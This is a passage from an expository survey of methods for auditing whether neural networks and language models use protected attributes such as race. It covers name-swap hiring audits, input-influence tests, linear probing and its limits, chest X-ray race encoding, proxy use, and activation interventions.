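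A particular name can affect a model's choice apart from any race it suggests. *Fragile preferences* reports comparisons between names chosen to avoid racial cues, in which Claude 3 Haiku still picked "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 trials. In an audit with only a few names per group, such preferences could look like an effect of race, so Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each group.

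A new name can also contradict the rest of the file. The network will almost never receive a real résumé that combines a man's name with a women's college, so its response to one may reveal little about how it handles real applicants. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, worked with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They replaced names, pronouns and colleges, and removed references to spouses and parenthood. The eight models they tested generally rated women and minority applicants moderately higher. The published version of the paper suggests that later training meant to correct bias may be responsible, which would also fit the reversal between GPT-3.5 and newer models.

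### Averages that hide opposite effects

Race can affect a model's scores even when the average effect is close to zero, because effects in opposite directions cancel out. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 résumés from 0 to 100 under randomly assigned names. Black candidates scored only 0.07 points lower than white candidates on average, because Black men scored 0.30 points lower than white men while Black women scored 0.16 points higher than white women. With a cutoff of 80, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to be hired than white men with similar qualifications.

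Effects can also cancel within a subgroup. In Gao and colleagues' audit, changing the name changed Llama-3.1-8B's decision in 15% of pairs (3,643), but the gap was only 3 percentage points because many of the changes went in opposite directions. The 15% figure is the relevant one for a claim that names affect individual decisions.

But some of those changes might have happened even with the same name, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) measured this. They had models write résumé summaries under eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and then had other models score candidates based on the summary's final, evaluative sentence. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, no group scored detectably better on average, but for 14% of résumés, the scores under different names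 differed by at least 2 points out of 10.

Nghiem and colleagues also ran each summary twice under the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name greatly changed the tone of the evaluative sentence, rerunning with the same name also changed it greatly. An auditor who never repeated a prompt would have attributed all of the changes to the name.

### Measuring the influence of one input

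When a network receives a list of separate inputs, such as income and age, a researcher can change one of them across the whole population. The simplest method is permutation, which randomly shuffles that input's values. Fisher and colleagues applied it to surrogates, but it also works on the network itself. Shuffling Z in the lending network changes most scores, while shuffling an input that the network multiplies by zero changes none.

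The computer scientists Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick generalised this idea in 2016 as quantitative input influence. The researcher chooses a quantity Q, such as the approval rate or the gap between two groups' approval rates, and calculates

influence = Q(actual inputs) − Q(inputs with one replaced by a random draw from the population)

In the lending network with widely spread incomes, the approval gap is 19 points. When each applicant gets a random person's Z instead of their own, the gap disappears, so the influence of income on the gap is the full 19 points.

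Replacing one input at a time can miss the influence of inputs that can substitute for each other. If a bank lends to anyone with either high income or high savings, and most applicants have both or neither, replacing income alone may change few decisions. Datta and colleagues therefore also replace inputs in groups. They divide the influence among the inputs using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each input adds over every possible order of replacement.

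Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2025), in *AICO*, object that shuffling adds unnecessary randomness to the measurement. Their test replaces the input with a fixed baseline, such as its average in the training data. For each person i in a test set, it calculates

Δᵢ = (quality of the prediction with the actual value) − (quality with the baseline value)

The researcher then tests whether the median Δ is above zero. If it isn't, each person has at most an even chance of a positive Δ. Among 100 people, 59 or more positive values would then occur less than 5% of the time, so a researcher who saw that many would call the input significant. The full test adds a random choice in borderline cases to make the false-alarm rate exactly 5%. It requires no retraining and no assumptions about the network's formula. In a model of credit card default, Giesecke and colleagues found that gender, marital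 status and age all had significant effects after accounting for past payments.

A non-significant result is weaker evidence than a significant one. If a network uses nationality only for the 10% of applicants with unusual employment histories, Δ is zero for the other 90%, so the median is zero and the test does not detect this use. The test can also miss an attribute that makes predictions worse, for example when the network deducts a point from group 1 without good reason, because Δ is then negative. Giesecke and colleagues allow users to replace prediction quality with a measure of the output alone, which is better for testing whether the network uses an attribute at all.

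### What to hold fixed

When inputs are correlated, the effect of changing one depends on whether the others change too. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) describes a hiring model for software engineers with two inputs, the applicant's degree subject and years of programming experience. The model gives a lot of weight to experience and almost none to the degree. But computer science students program during their studies, so the degree leads to more experience.

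Suppose the score is 2 × years of experience + 0 × degree. Suppose also that computer science graduates have 3 more years of experience than other applicants, 2 because of the degree and 1 because people who already program tend to choose it.

| Question | What differs | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| What if the application listed a computer science degree? | The degree only | 0 |
| What if the applicant had studied computer science? | The degree and 2 years of experience | 4 |
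| How much higher do computer science graduates score? | The degree and 3 years of experience | 6 |

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) explains the difference between the last two. Changing an input breaks its association with whatever influenced it, whereas comparing people who already differ on that input keeps the association. A paired audit is enough to answer only the first question, because the second also requires knowing how a degree affects experience.

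Holding the other inputs fixed can also create impossible applicants. If postcode matches group membership exactly, it is impossible to tell from past decisions which of the two a network uses. A paired audit can distinguish them by changing the group and leaving the postcode alone, which is an advantage over regression. However, the training data contain no such combination. A complicated network could respond to it erratically, and the audit would then detect a dependence that affects no real applicant. For this reason, Giesecke and colleagues suggest avoiding baseline values in regions with little training data.

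### When there is no input to change

The original lending network never receives G, so f(x, G = 1) is undefined. The researcher can change Z, but that changes an applicant's income. A network can still rely indirectly on an attribute that was left out because, as Tschantz notes, machine learning can effectively recreate it from the other inputs.

Gaebler and colleagues describe a model that deletes names and pronouns before rating an application. An audit that changes names would correctly find that they have no effect, but the model could still infer race or gender from the rest of the text. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from their Texas applications, a simple classifier could still predict race and gender quite accurately, and the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed. Neither result proves that the model relied on proxies,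 because the groups may have differed in their qualifications.

Researchers can instead change a suspected proxy. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black university or a mostly white one of similar standing. Models favoured the candidates from historically Black universities. The universities differ in other ways too, so the strongest evidence that the models were responding to race came from changing their activations.

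This approach works only for proxies that somebody thinks to test. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which dialect alone changed models' decisions, an effect that an audit limited to names would miss. It is hard to choose what to change in a chest X-ray, because no known part of the image records the patient's race. An intention to deceive isn't an input, so a researcher can change only the instruction that might provoke it.

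## Reading a feature from a network's activations

When there is no input to change, as with race in a chest X-ray, a researcher with access to the network's activations can ask instead whether they differ by race in a way that a simple formula can pick up. The usual formula is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations. Training and scoring one takes five steps:

1. Choose a layer, run the network on cases whose labels are known, and store the activations h for each case. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.
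2. Set some cases aside for testing. If a patient has several scans, keep them all on the same side of the split.
3. Find the weights w and the constant b for which the formula below gives the correct labels the highest probability in the training cases.
4. Apply the formula to the test cases and calculate its accuracy or its area under the curve (AUC).
5. Compare the result with a baseline. If 80% of the scans come from white patients, a formula that ignores the activations and always answers "white" is right 80% of the time.

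probability of the label = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.

Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe's score depends on the network, the data that trained the network, the probe, and the data used to train and test the probe. A good score therefore supports only the claim that this kind of probe can predict the feature from this layer better than the baseline on cases like these.

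A probe's score can't show whether a network uses a feature, but early users of probes often claimed that it could. Some thought that a linear probe revealed features the network used, while a more complicated probe might infer features it didn't use. This view is partly reasonable, because the network's later layers also start by taking weighted sums of activations, so they could pick up a linearly decodable feature in one step.

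### Probes that succeed on random labels

A probe can do well by memorising its training data. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from a set of 45 tags, using the activations of the language model ELMo. They then assigned every distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. No rule of grammar helps with this control task, so a probe has to learn each word's tag separately. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

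| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags, but more than 20 points better on random tags. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may just make it easier to identify the word, and a word's identity is a good guide to its part of speech.

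Selectivity remains a standard baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents it as one, but it has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that the ideal solution to a control task is a look-up table that returns the tag each word had in training, whereas real tagging depends on context, since "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations can't contain any information about random labels. If the activations identify the word, a probe can use them to look up the word's tag, so a high score on random tags reflects the network as well as the probe.

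Control tasks are also less useful for features of a whole input, such as a patient's race. Suppose a researcher gives every patient in an X-ray collection a random label, then splits the data by patient, so that no patient appears in both the training and the test data. Memorised labels won't help on the test data, so every probe will score at chance, however large it is. Memorisation is therefore not the main worry about probes for race when the data are split this way.

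*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) replaced the random labels with labels from a rival account of how the data arose. Jin and Rinard probed a language model trained on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text gave the grid before and after each program, but not the steps in between, which were what they probed for. They scored one probe on the true steps and another on the steps that would follow if the commands obeyed different rules. If the rival steps are in general at least as easy to decode, any advantage for the true steps must come partly from what the model learned. They concluded that their model had learned to represent the missing steps. The method requires an exact alternative to the rules behind the data, which is available for a toy programming language but hard to imagine for race.

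### How much the probe has to learn

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, approached the problem of random labels by measuring how much a probe has to learn to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice knows the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 3 bits when p is 1/8. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total has to include the bits needed to get him one.

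One way to include it is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without any help. Both of them train a probe on it, use that probe for the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. If there are K possible labels and t₁ cases in the first block, then

description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block, using the probe trained on all earlier blocks)

If a probe can learn the feature from a few examples, it predicts well early on and the description is short.

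Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large probe. On ELMo's first layer, its accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter description (173 kilobits against 302). Description lengths were also stable across ten probe settings, so a researcher doesn't need to search for a probe of the right size. *Pareto Probing* (2020) instead weighs accuracy against complexity over a range of probes. Researchers still use description length, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

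A short description means that the feature is easy to extract. This may be some evidence of use, since Belinkov cites a study in which networks' predictions tended to follow a feature more when it was easier to extract. However, group membership would have one of the shortest descriptions possible in the lending network that holds an idle copy of it, even though that copy affects nothing.

### What the activations add to a baseline

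Strictly speaking, a network's activations can't contain more information about a patient's race than the X-ray they were computed from, because processing data can't add information. Hewitt argues in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* that probing should measure what the network makes easier to predict. The simplest way to do this is to subtract a baseline probe's score from the activation probe's score. The baseline probe might use the raw input, or each word without its context.

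Simple subtraction can go wrong when the activations and the baseline contain different things. Suppose a baseline probe tags three of the four words in a sentence correctly but misses "record", because it always gives the word's most common tag. The activations contain information only about words with an unusual tag, so a probe on them gets "record" right and the other three wrong. Subtraction gives 25% − 75% = −50%, although the activations supply exactly what the baseline lacks. Conditional probing gives the second probe both sources:

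gain = (performance with activations and baseline) − (performance with baseline alone)

Here the gain is 100% − 75% = 25%.

For the lending network, the natural baseline is income. The original network's activations contain only Z, so the gain over income is zero. In the network with the idle copy of G, accuracy rises from about 60% to 100% when incomes are widely spread. Conditional probing correctly shows that only the second network carries information about group membership beyond what income reveals, but neither network uses that extra information. Hewitt deliberately sets the question of use aside. He argues that because people adapt the same network to many later tasks, it is useful to know what is easy to extract from it, whether or not its current output depends on that information.

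### Networks encode features their task does not need

Something like the idle copy happens in ordinary training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version, they kept only pairs of sentences whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed for tense on separate sentences, some in the past tense and some in the present.

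For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate after past-tense training and 82.9% accurate after training on the same amount of ordinary data, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and object. Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings, accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, but it was again nearly the same whether or not tense varied during training.

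They also built an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. Probes detected whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance, though accuracy was lower for smaller networks. Larger probes weren't consistently more accurate, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

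These experiments show that training did not reward the networks for using the feature, but they don't rule out that the outputs depended on it. They are still a serious problem for inferring use from probe accuracy, which was almost the same whether or not the feature could have been useful.

### Why a probe's weights do not locate the feature

A researcher might hope to find where a network stores a feature by looking for the activations with the largest probe weights. Stefan Haufe and colleagues explained in 2014, in work on brain recordings, why this can fail. Suppose there are two channels:

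x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

Suppose a network has two channels, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the signal of interest and n is noise unrelated to it. The best linear decoder of s is x₁ − x₂, which recovers it exactly. The second channel contains nothing about s, but it gets a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the first channel's, because it cancels the noise. If s and n have equal variance, x₁ alone accounts for only half the variance in s.

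To find which channels carry the signal, Haufe and colleagues recommend calculating how each channel varies with the decoder's output ŝ:

pattern for channel j = covariance(xⱼ, ŝ) / variance(ŝ)

In the example, ŝ equals s, so the pattern is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, as it should be.

The pattern doesn't show what a network uses either. If later layers compute x₁ − x₂, changing x₂ changes the output, although x₂ carries no signal. If they use only x₁, changing x₂ has no effect, despite its large probe weight. In image networks, *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) found only partial overlap between the units that were best for probing and those whose removal did the most harm.

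### When two features coincide

The labels used to train a probe can mislead too. Suppose a hospital uses scanner A for 90% of its Black patients and scanner B for 90% of its white patients, and a network's activations record only the scanner. A probe trained to predict race will be right 90% of the time. At another hospital, where the choice of scanner has nothing to do with race, it will be right half the time. If the first hospital had used scanner A for all its Black patients and scanner B for all its white patients, the labels "Black" and "scanner A" would have been identical in the training data. Training on either label would produce the same probe, so a researcher couldn't tell from the data which feature the probe reads.

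This is closely related to omitted-variable bias. Suppose an activation is h = βA + γB, where A is race and B is the scanner, each coded as 0 or 1. The average difference in h between the racial groups is β + γδ, where δ is the difference between the groups in how often they get the scanner coded 1. Here β is 0, γ is 1 and δ is 0.8, so the activation differs by 0.8 between the groups even though it doesn't respond to race. To address this, the researcher can compare patients who had the same scanner, include the scanner as a baseline in conditional probing, or test the probe on data where race and scanner are uncorrelated.

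The analogy with omitted-variable bias is limited because a probing experiment doesn't include the network's output. A regression of the network's scores on race that included every omitted variable would show how much race itself adds to the score, at least if the formula is right. Removing every confounder from a probing experiment would show only that the activations carry race itself, as they do in the network with the idle copy. The two cases also differ in where the error lies. An omitted variable makes the estimated effect of race wrong, whereas the probe's 90% accuracy correctly measures how decodable race is at the first hospital, and the mistake is to conclude from it that the activations respond to race and not to the scanner.

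### Race in chest X-rays

Most of the results in Gichoya and colleagues' *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* come from networks trained to predict self-reported race, not networks built for diagnosis. Networks trained on one of three chest X-ray collections, each with more than 220,000 images, remained accurate on the others, with AUCs of at least 0.91. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 on whole scans) and mammograms (0.81).

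Possible confounders such as age, sex, diagnoses and body build together predicted race with an AUC of only about 0.65. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment still predicted race, so differences between scanners are unlikely to explain the result. In most cases, the networks predicted race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole. They could still predict it after filtering had removed so much of the image that the radiologists on the team could not tell it was an X-ray. These tests rule out the obvious explanations but do not identify what the networks respond to.

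The answer may differ for other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart). Networks predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but they predicted race less accurately, and those predictions transferred poorly. The study concludes that the networks were probably predicting race through known confounders.

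Gichoya and colleagues write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability", meaning the ability to predict race, to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. They base this on the networks' ability to predict race and on earlier reports of racial gaps in diagnostic performance. Both findings could be true without the ability causing the gaps.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, investigated whether disease classifiers rely on race. They used 127,118 scans of 42,884 patients from CheXpert, a public collection. They trained a network to detect 14 conditions, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from the last set of activations. The new layer amounts to a linear probe. For comparison, they did the same with a disease network trained only on white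 patients and a network trained on ordinary photographs. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

| Network that supplied the activations | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease network, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease network, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

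The photograph network was never trained on medical images, so it can't have learned to detect race in them, and even a network with random weights did better than chance. The probe's success on the disease network is therefore no evidence that training for diagnosis taught that network to recognise race.

A probe can also read race from the same activations that determine a diagnosis, even if the diagnosis doesn't depend on the quantity the probe computes. Suppose the disease score is x₁ + x₂, and x₁ − x₂ differs by race, so a probe can use x₁ − x₂ to predict race. Raising x₁ by 1 and lowering x₂ by 1 changes the probe's reading by 2 but leaves the disease score unchanged.

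Glocker and colleagues call a positive probe result necessary but not sufficient for a network to be using a feature. On this view, a probe detects every feature the network uses but may also detect many that it doesn't use. If a positive result means a high score, "necessary" is too strong, because the lending network with widely spread incomes shows that a network can use a feature that the probe doesn't score highly.

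They therefore added three other kinds of evidence. First, they resampled the test patients so that the racial groups matched in size, age and rates of disease. In the original CheXpert test data, the network wrongly cleared 23% of the Black patients who had some abnormality, compared with 20% of the white patients. After resampling, both figures were 20%. But a gap remained for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, which the network detected in 72% of affected Black patients and 78% of affected white patients.

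Next, they trained a single network to predict disease, race and sex together. It detected disease about as well as the original, which suggests that adding race information did not help. Its AUC for predicting race was about 0.17 higher than that of the probe on the original network, so the original network encoded race far less clearly than it could have.

Finally, Glocker and colleagues looked at the directions in which the activations varied most. In the network trained on all three tasks, disease appeared mainly along one direction and race along others. In the disease-only network, plots showed no obvious grouping by race or sex, although younger patients clustered with healthy ones. The lack of grouping is at most weak evidence that the network didn't use race or sex, since a final layer can depend on a direction in which the activations vary little. Statistical tests also found some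 association between race and the disease scores. Glocker and colleagues concluded that they had no strong evidence that the networks used race, but that they could have missed weak effects.

### Encoded demographics and gaps in performance

If networks use race or age as a shortcut to a diagnosis, those that encode it more strongly might have larger gaps in performance between groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* turns this idea into a test by measuring the correlation between how well a probe predicts an attribute and how unfair the network is.

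Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for the same correlation on a larger scale. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray collection from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings. They froze each network, trained a probe for the attribute, and compared the probe's AUC with the difference in the network's error rates between groups. Among networks that diagnosed reasonably well, the correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising patients with no abnormality, 0.71 for race in detecting pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. Networks with weaker demographic encoding were also often the fairest on images from other hospitals.

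This is better evidence than a single probe result because the researchers varied the training themselves. *Drop the shortcuts* reports similar evidence that altering the training images made race harder to detect and diagnoses fairer. But a change in training can weaken the encoding of race and narrow the gap between groups through separate mechanisms. For example, some of the methods that Yang and colleagues compared give extra weight to under-represented groups, which could reduce errors in those groups whether or not the network had been using race. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network may encode demographics without using them, although their abstract states that medical imaging AI "leverages demographic shortcuts".

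Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding, use and performance gaps separately. They froze general-purpose image networks and trained linear classifiers on their activations to detect ten findings in 230,697 scans. To estimate use, they subtracted the part of the activations that a patient characteristic could linearly predict, retrained the classifiers, and recorded how much the AUC for the findings fell.

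| Characteristic | AUC of a probe for it | Average fall in AUC for the findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to decode, but removing it had by far the largest effect. Across all 24 characteristics, the effect of removing one depended mainly on how strongly it was associated with the finding in the patient data. How well a probe could decode it explained very little beyond that.

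The AUC gap between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups averaged 0.069. In the six networks tested, removing race reduced the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Some of the gap may be noise, because Kim and colleagues compared the best and worst groups for each finding, and some groups were small. When they averaged each group's AUC over the findings, the averages ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

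These results are evidence against assuming that encoded race must be driving a gap, but they don't prove that the original classifier didn't use race. Only linear information about race was removed, and a more flexible probe could still recover race from what remained, with an AUC of 0.91. Retraining could also let the classifier replace the lost information with something correlated with it. A small fall in performance therefore shows only that a new classifier can do nearly as well without the linear race signal.

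The two studies also differ in that Yang and colleagues trained whole networks for a diagnosis and measured gaps in error rates at a cutoff, while Kim and colleagues kept general-purpose networks frozen and measured gaps in AUC. Both could be right if networks come to depend on demographics mainly when developers train them for a particular diagnosis. Kim and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold after such training, which is common in deployed systems.

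## Changing the activations to test for use

A probe measures what someone could read from a network's activations. To find out whether the network uses that information, a researcher has to change the activations that carry it and see what happens to the output. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) combines these two ideas in its definition of proxy use. A program has proxy use of an attribute if one of its intermediate results is closely associated with the attribute and also affects the output.

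### A definition with two thresholds

Suppose a program computes an intermediate result M from its inputs x, and then computes its output f from x and M. To measure the association between M and an attribute G, Datta and colleagues use normalised mutual information:

association = 1 − [H(M | G) + H(G | M)] / H(M, G)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(M | G) is how uncertain M remains to someone who knows G, H(G | M) is the reverse, and H(M, G) is the uncertainty about the pair. The association is 1 if M and G determine each other, and 0 if they are unrelated. To measure influence, Datta and colleagues replace one person's M with that of a second person, x′, drawn at random:

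influence = probability that f(x, M(x)) ≠ f(x, M(x′))

The auditor sets a minimum for both association and influence. In the lending network with the idle copy of G, the copy has an association of 1 and an influence of 0, so it doesn't count. The original network is harder to classify. If the bank recorded only whether income was above or below 0.25, the midpoint between the groups, that record's association with group membership would be about 0.01 if incomes were widely spread and 0.90 if they were tightly clustered.

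Datta and colleagues designed the definition to catch uses that the decisions alone don't reveal. Suppose a retailer can tell from purchases such as prenatal vitamins that a customer is pregnant. It sends advertisements for baby products to pregnant customers who read its advertisements and, to hide this, to customers who aren't pregnant and never read them. If half the customers are pregnant and half of each group read advertisements, half of each group will be sent one, so a benchmark test would find no disparity. But the intermediate result "bought products that indicate pregnancy" has an association of 1 with pregnancy, and replacing its value with a random customer's value changes the decision half the time. A companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), gives a similar example in which a bank infers race from postcodes and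 hides this by also offering loans to people who are unlikely to want one.

The association has to run both ways because enough inputs together can predict almost anything. Suppose each customer buys one of four equally popular products, two bought only by pregnant customers and two only by other customers. A retailer that advertises to buyers of one product from each pair isn't using pregnancy, since it selects half of the pregnant customers and half of the others. But its rule depends on the purchase record, which predicts pregnancy perfectly, so if prediction in one direction were enough, the retailer would count as using pregnancy. Under the two-way formula, the record's association with pregnancy is only 0.5, because knowing that someone is pregnant isn't enough to tell which product they bought. With 100 equally popular products split the same way, it would be 0.15.

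Proxy use is not always wrong, and Datta and colleagues leave people to judge when it is. For example, people might decide that a lender may consider income even where it is a proxy for a protected attribute.

The definition depends on a program's steps as well as its outputs. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based on inputs and outputs alone can meet four reasonable conditions. One condition is that a program that uses an attribute still counts as using it when the attribute is replaced by a perfect predictor of it. They tested their method on decision trees and linear models, whose steps are easy to list. In a neural network, any weighted sum of activations could be an intermediate result, so researchers need ways to choose which sums to test and to change them.

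### Erasing, swapping and searching

One intervention is to erase a direction. If v is a direction in the space of activations, scaled to length 1, then v·h is how far the activations h extend along it. The researcher replaces h with

h′ = h − (v·h)v

and lets the later layers run as usual. In amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2020, the directions come from probes. The researcher trains a probe, erases its direction, trains another on what is left, and continues until no linear probe can predict the feature. If the network then does its task less well, it presumably needed something that the erasure removed. The chest X-ray study that removed race from activations retrained its classifiers afterwards, so they could make up for the loss. In amnesic probing, the later layers stay as they were.

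Repeated erasure can remove other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with two newer methods that aim only to make the groups' average activations equal. On nouns, performance fell by 16 percentage points with repeated erasure, by 5 with one of the newer methods, and not at all with the other. On determiners such as "the", it fell by at least 68 points with all three. When the researchers then supplied the correct labels for the erased feature, performance improved with all three methods but came much closer to the original level with the newer two, so some of the damage from repeated erasure was unrelated to the feature.

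Another intervention, which researchers call activation patching or an interchange intervention, takes the new activation from another real input:

1. Run the network on a source input and store the activations of one component.
2. Run it on a base input, but replace that component's activations with the stored ones.
3. Let the later layers finish, and check whether the output moves towards the output for the source.

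A component usually carries several features, so a researcher may want to swap along only one direction:

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, learns v from the results of such swaps. To find a direction for race, for example, the researcher can get a target output by running the network on one applicant's qualifications with another's name. Training then adjusts v, or several directions together, until swapping along them produces the target output. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test swaps that give the target output.

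### Where probes and swaps disagree

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with activation swaps in a 12-layer image network that counts black shapes with perfect accuracy. The network divides an image into patches and has a set of activations for each. It computes the final count from a separate set, the CLS token.

One experiment used an image with shapes A and B and another with only A. Copying the middle-layer activations for A's patch from the first image into the second changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although the patch contained the same shape in both images. In those layers, probes recovered the total count from such patches poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered it with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping the patches' activations no longer had any effect. For the CLS token, probes were already about 90% accurate by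 the middle layers, but swaps changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the network gathers the count from the patches in the middle layers and keeps updating the CLS token until near the end. Swapping the CLS token too early would then have no effect because later layers overwrite it. The final-layer patches still hold the count, but the network no longer uses that copy. A swap therefore tests only whether the rest of the computation depends on the swapped copy at that layer.

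The middle-layer patches don't hold an exact count either. When the source image had three shapes and the base image had one, copying the shared shape's activations from source to base raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. These activations affect the count, but it is less clear what they represent.

### Accurate probes that point the wrong way

Researchers often intervene along a direction taken from a probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that this can fail even when the network uses the feature and the probe is very accurate. They studied probes that predict a number by linear regression, with and without a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the error that training minimises.

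Their explanation starts by describing the activations along uncorrelated directions, known as principal components. The probe's weight on each one is then

w = cov / (variance + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the activations along that direction and the target, variance is that of the activations along it, and n is the number of cases. Without a penalty, λ is 0, and a direction with very little variance can get a large weight from a tiny covariance.

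Chance alone can produce such a covariance. With 8,000 cases and a target whose standard deviation is 1, a direction unrelated to the target will typically get a weight of about 1.1 if its activations have a standard deviation of 0.01, and about 0.001 if they have a standard deviation of 10. A penalty of λ = 10,000 reduces the first weight to about 0.0001 and hardly changes the second. Haufe's noise channel also got a large weight without carrying any signal, but it helped the decoder, whereas these weights fit chance patterns in the sample.

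Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, an open language model, using 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They trained probes to predict a person's birth year from the activations at the end of the name. Along each probe's direction, they then replaced one person's activation (the base) with another's (the source) and asked the model to complete "was born in 19" for the base. If the direction carries the birth year, the model should answer near 8 for a base born in the 1920s and a source born in the 1980s. The intervention loss is the average squared difference, in decades, between the model's answer and the source's true decade.

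| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| Alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The probe without a penalty predicted birth years best on the data used to fit it, but swapping along its direction left the loss at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe and alignment search roughly halved the loss, although a loss of 6.4 still means a typical error of 25 years.

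Testing the probes on new people would have revealed the problem. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the data, the unpenalized probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

It would not have revealed the problem in their other experiment, on a small transformer that predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends on how likely each state is, so the researchers could calculate the correct output after any intervention. On held-out sequences, the unpenalized probe had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error (0.0004 against 0.005), yet changing the activations along its directions barely affected the output. When they fitted the probes to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, the intervention loss was 0.21 for the unpenalized probe and about 0.002 for both the ridge probe and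 alignment search. More than 90% of the unpenalized probe's squared weight was on a single direction with almost no variance.

Changing several directions together might affect the answer even if changing each one alone does not. To check this in Llama-2-7B, the researchers ran alignment search within the 100 components that had the most weight in the probe trained without a penalty. The search found no direction that affected the answer.

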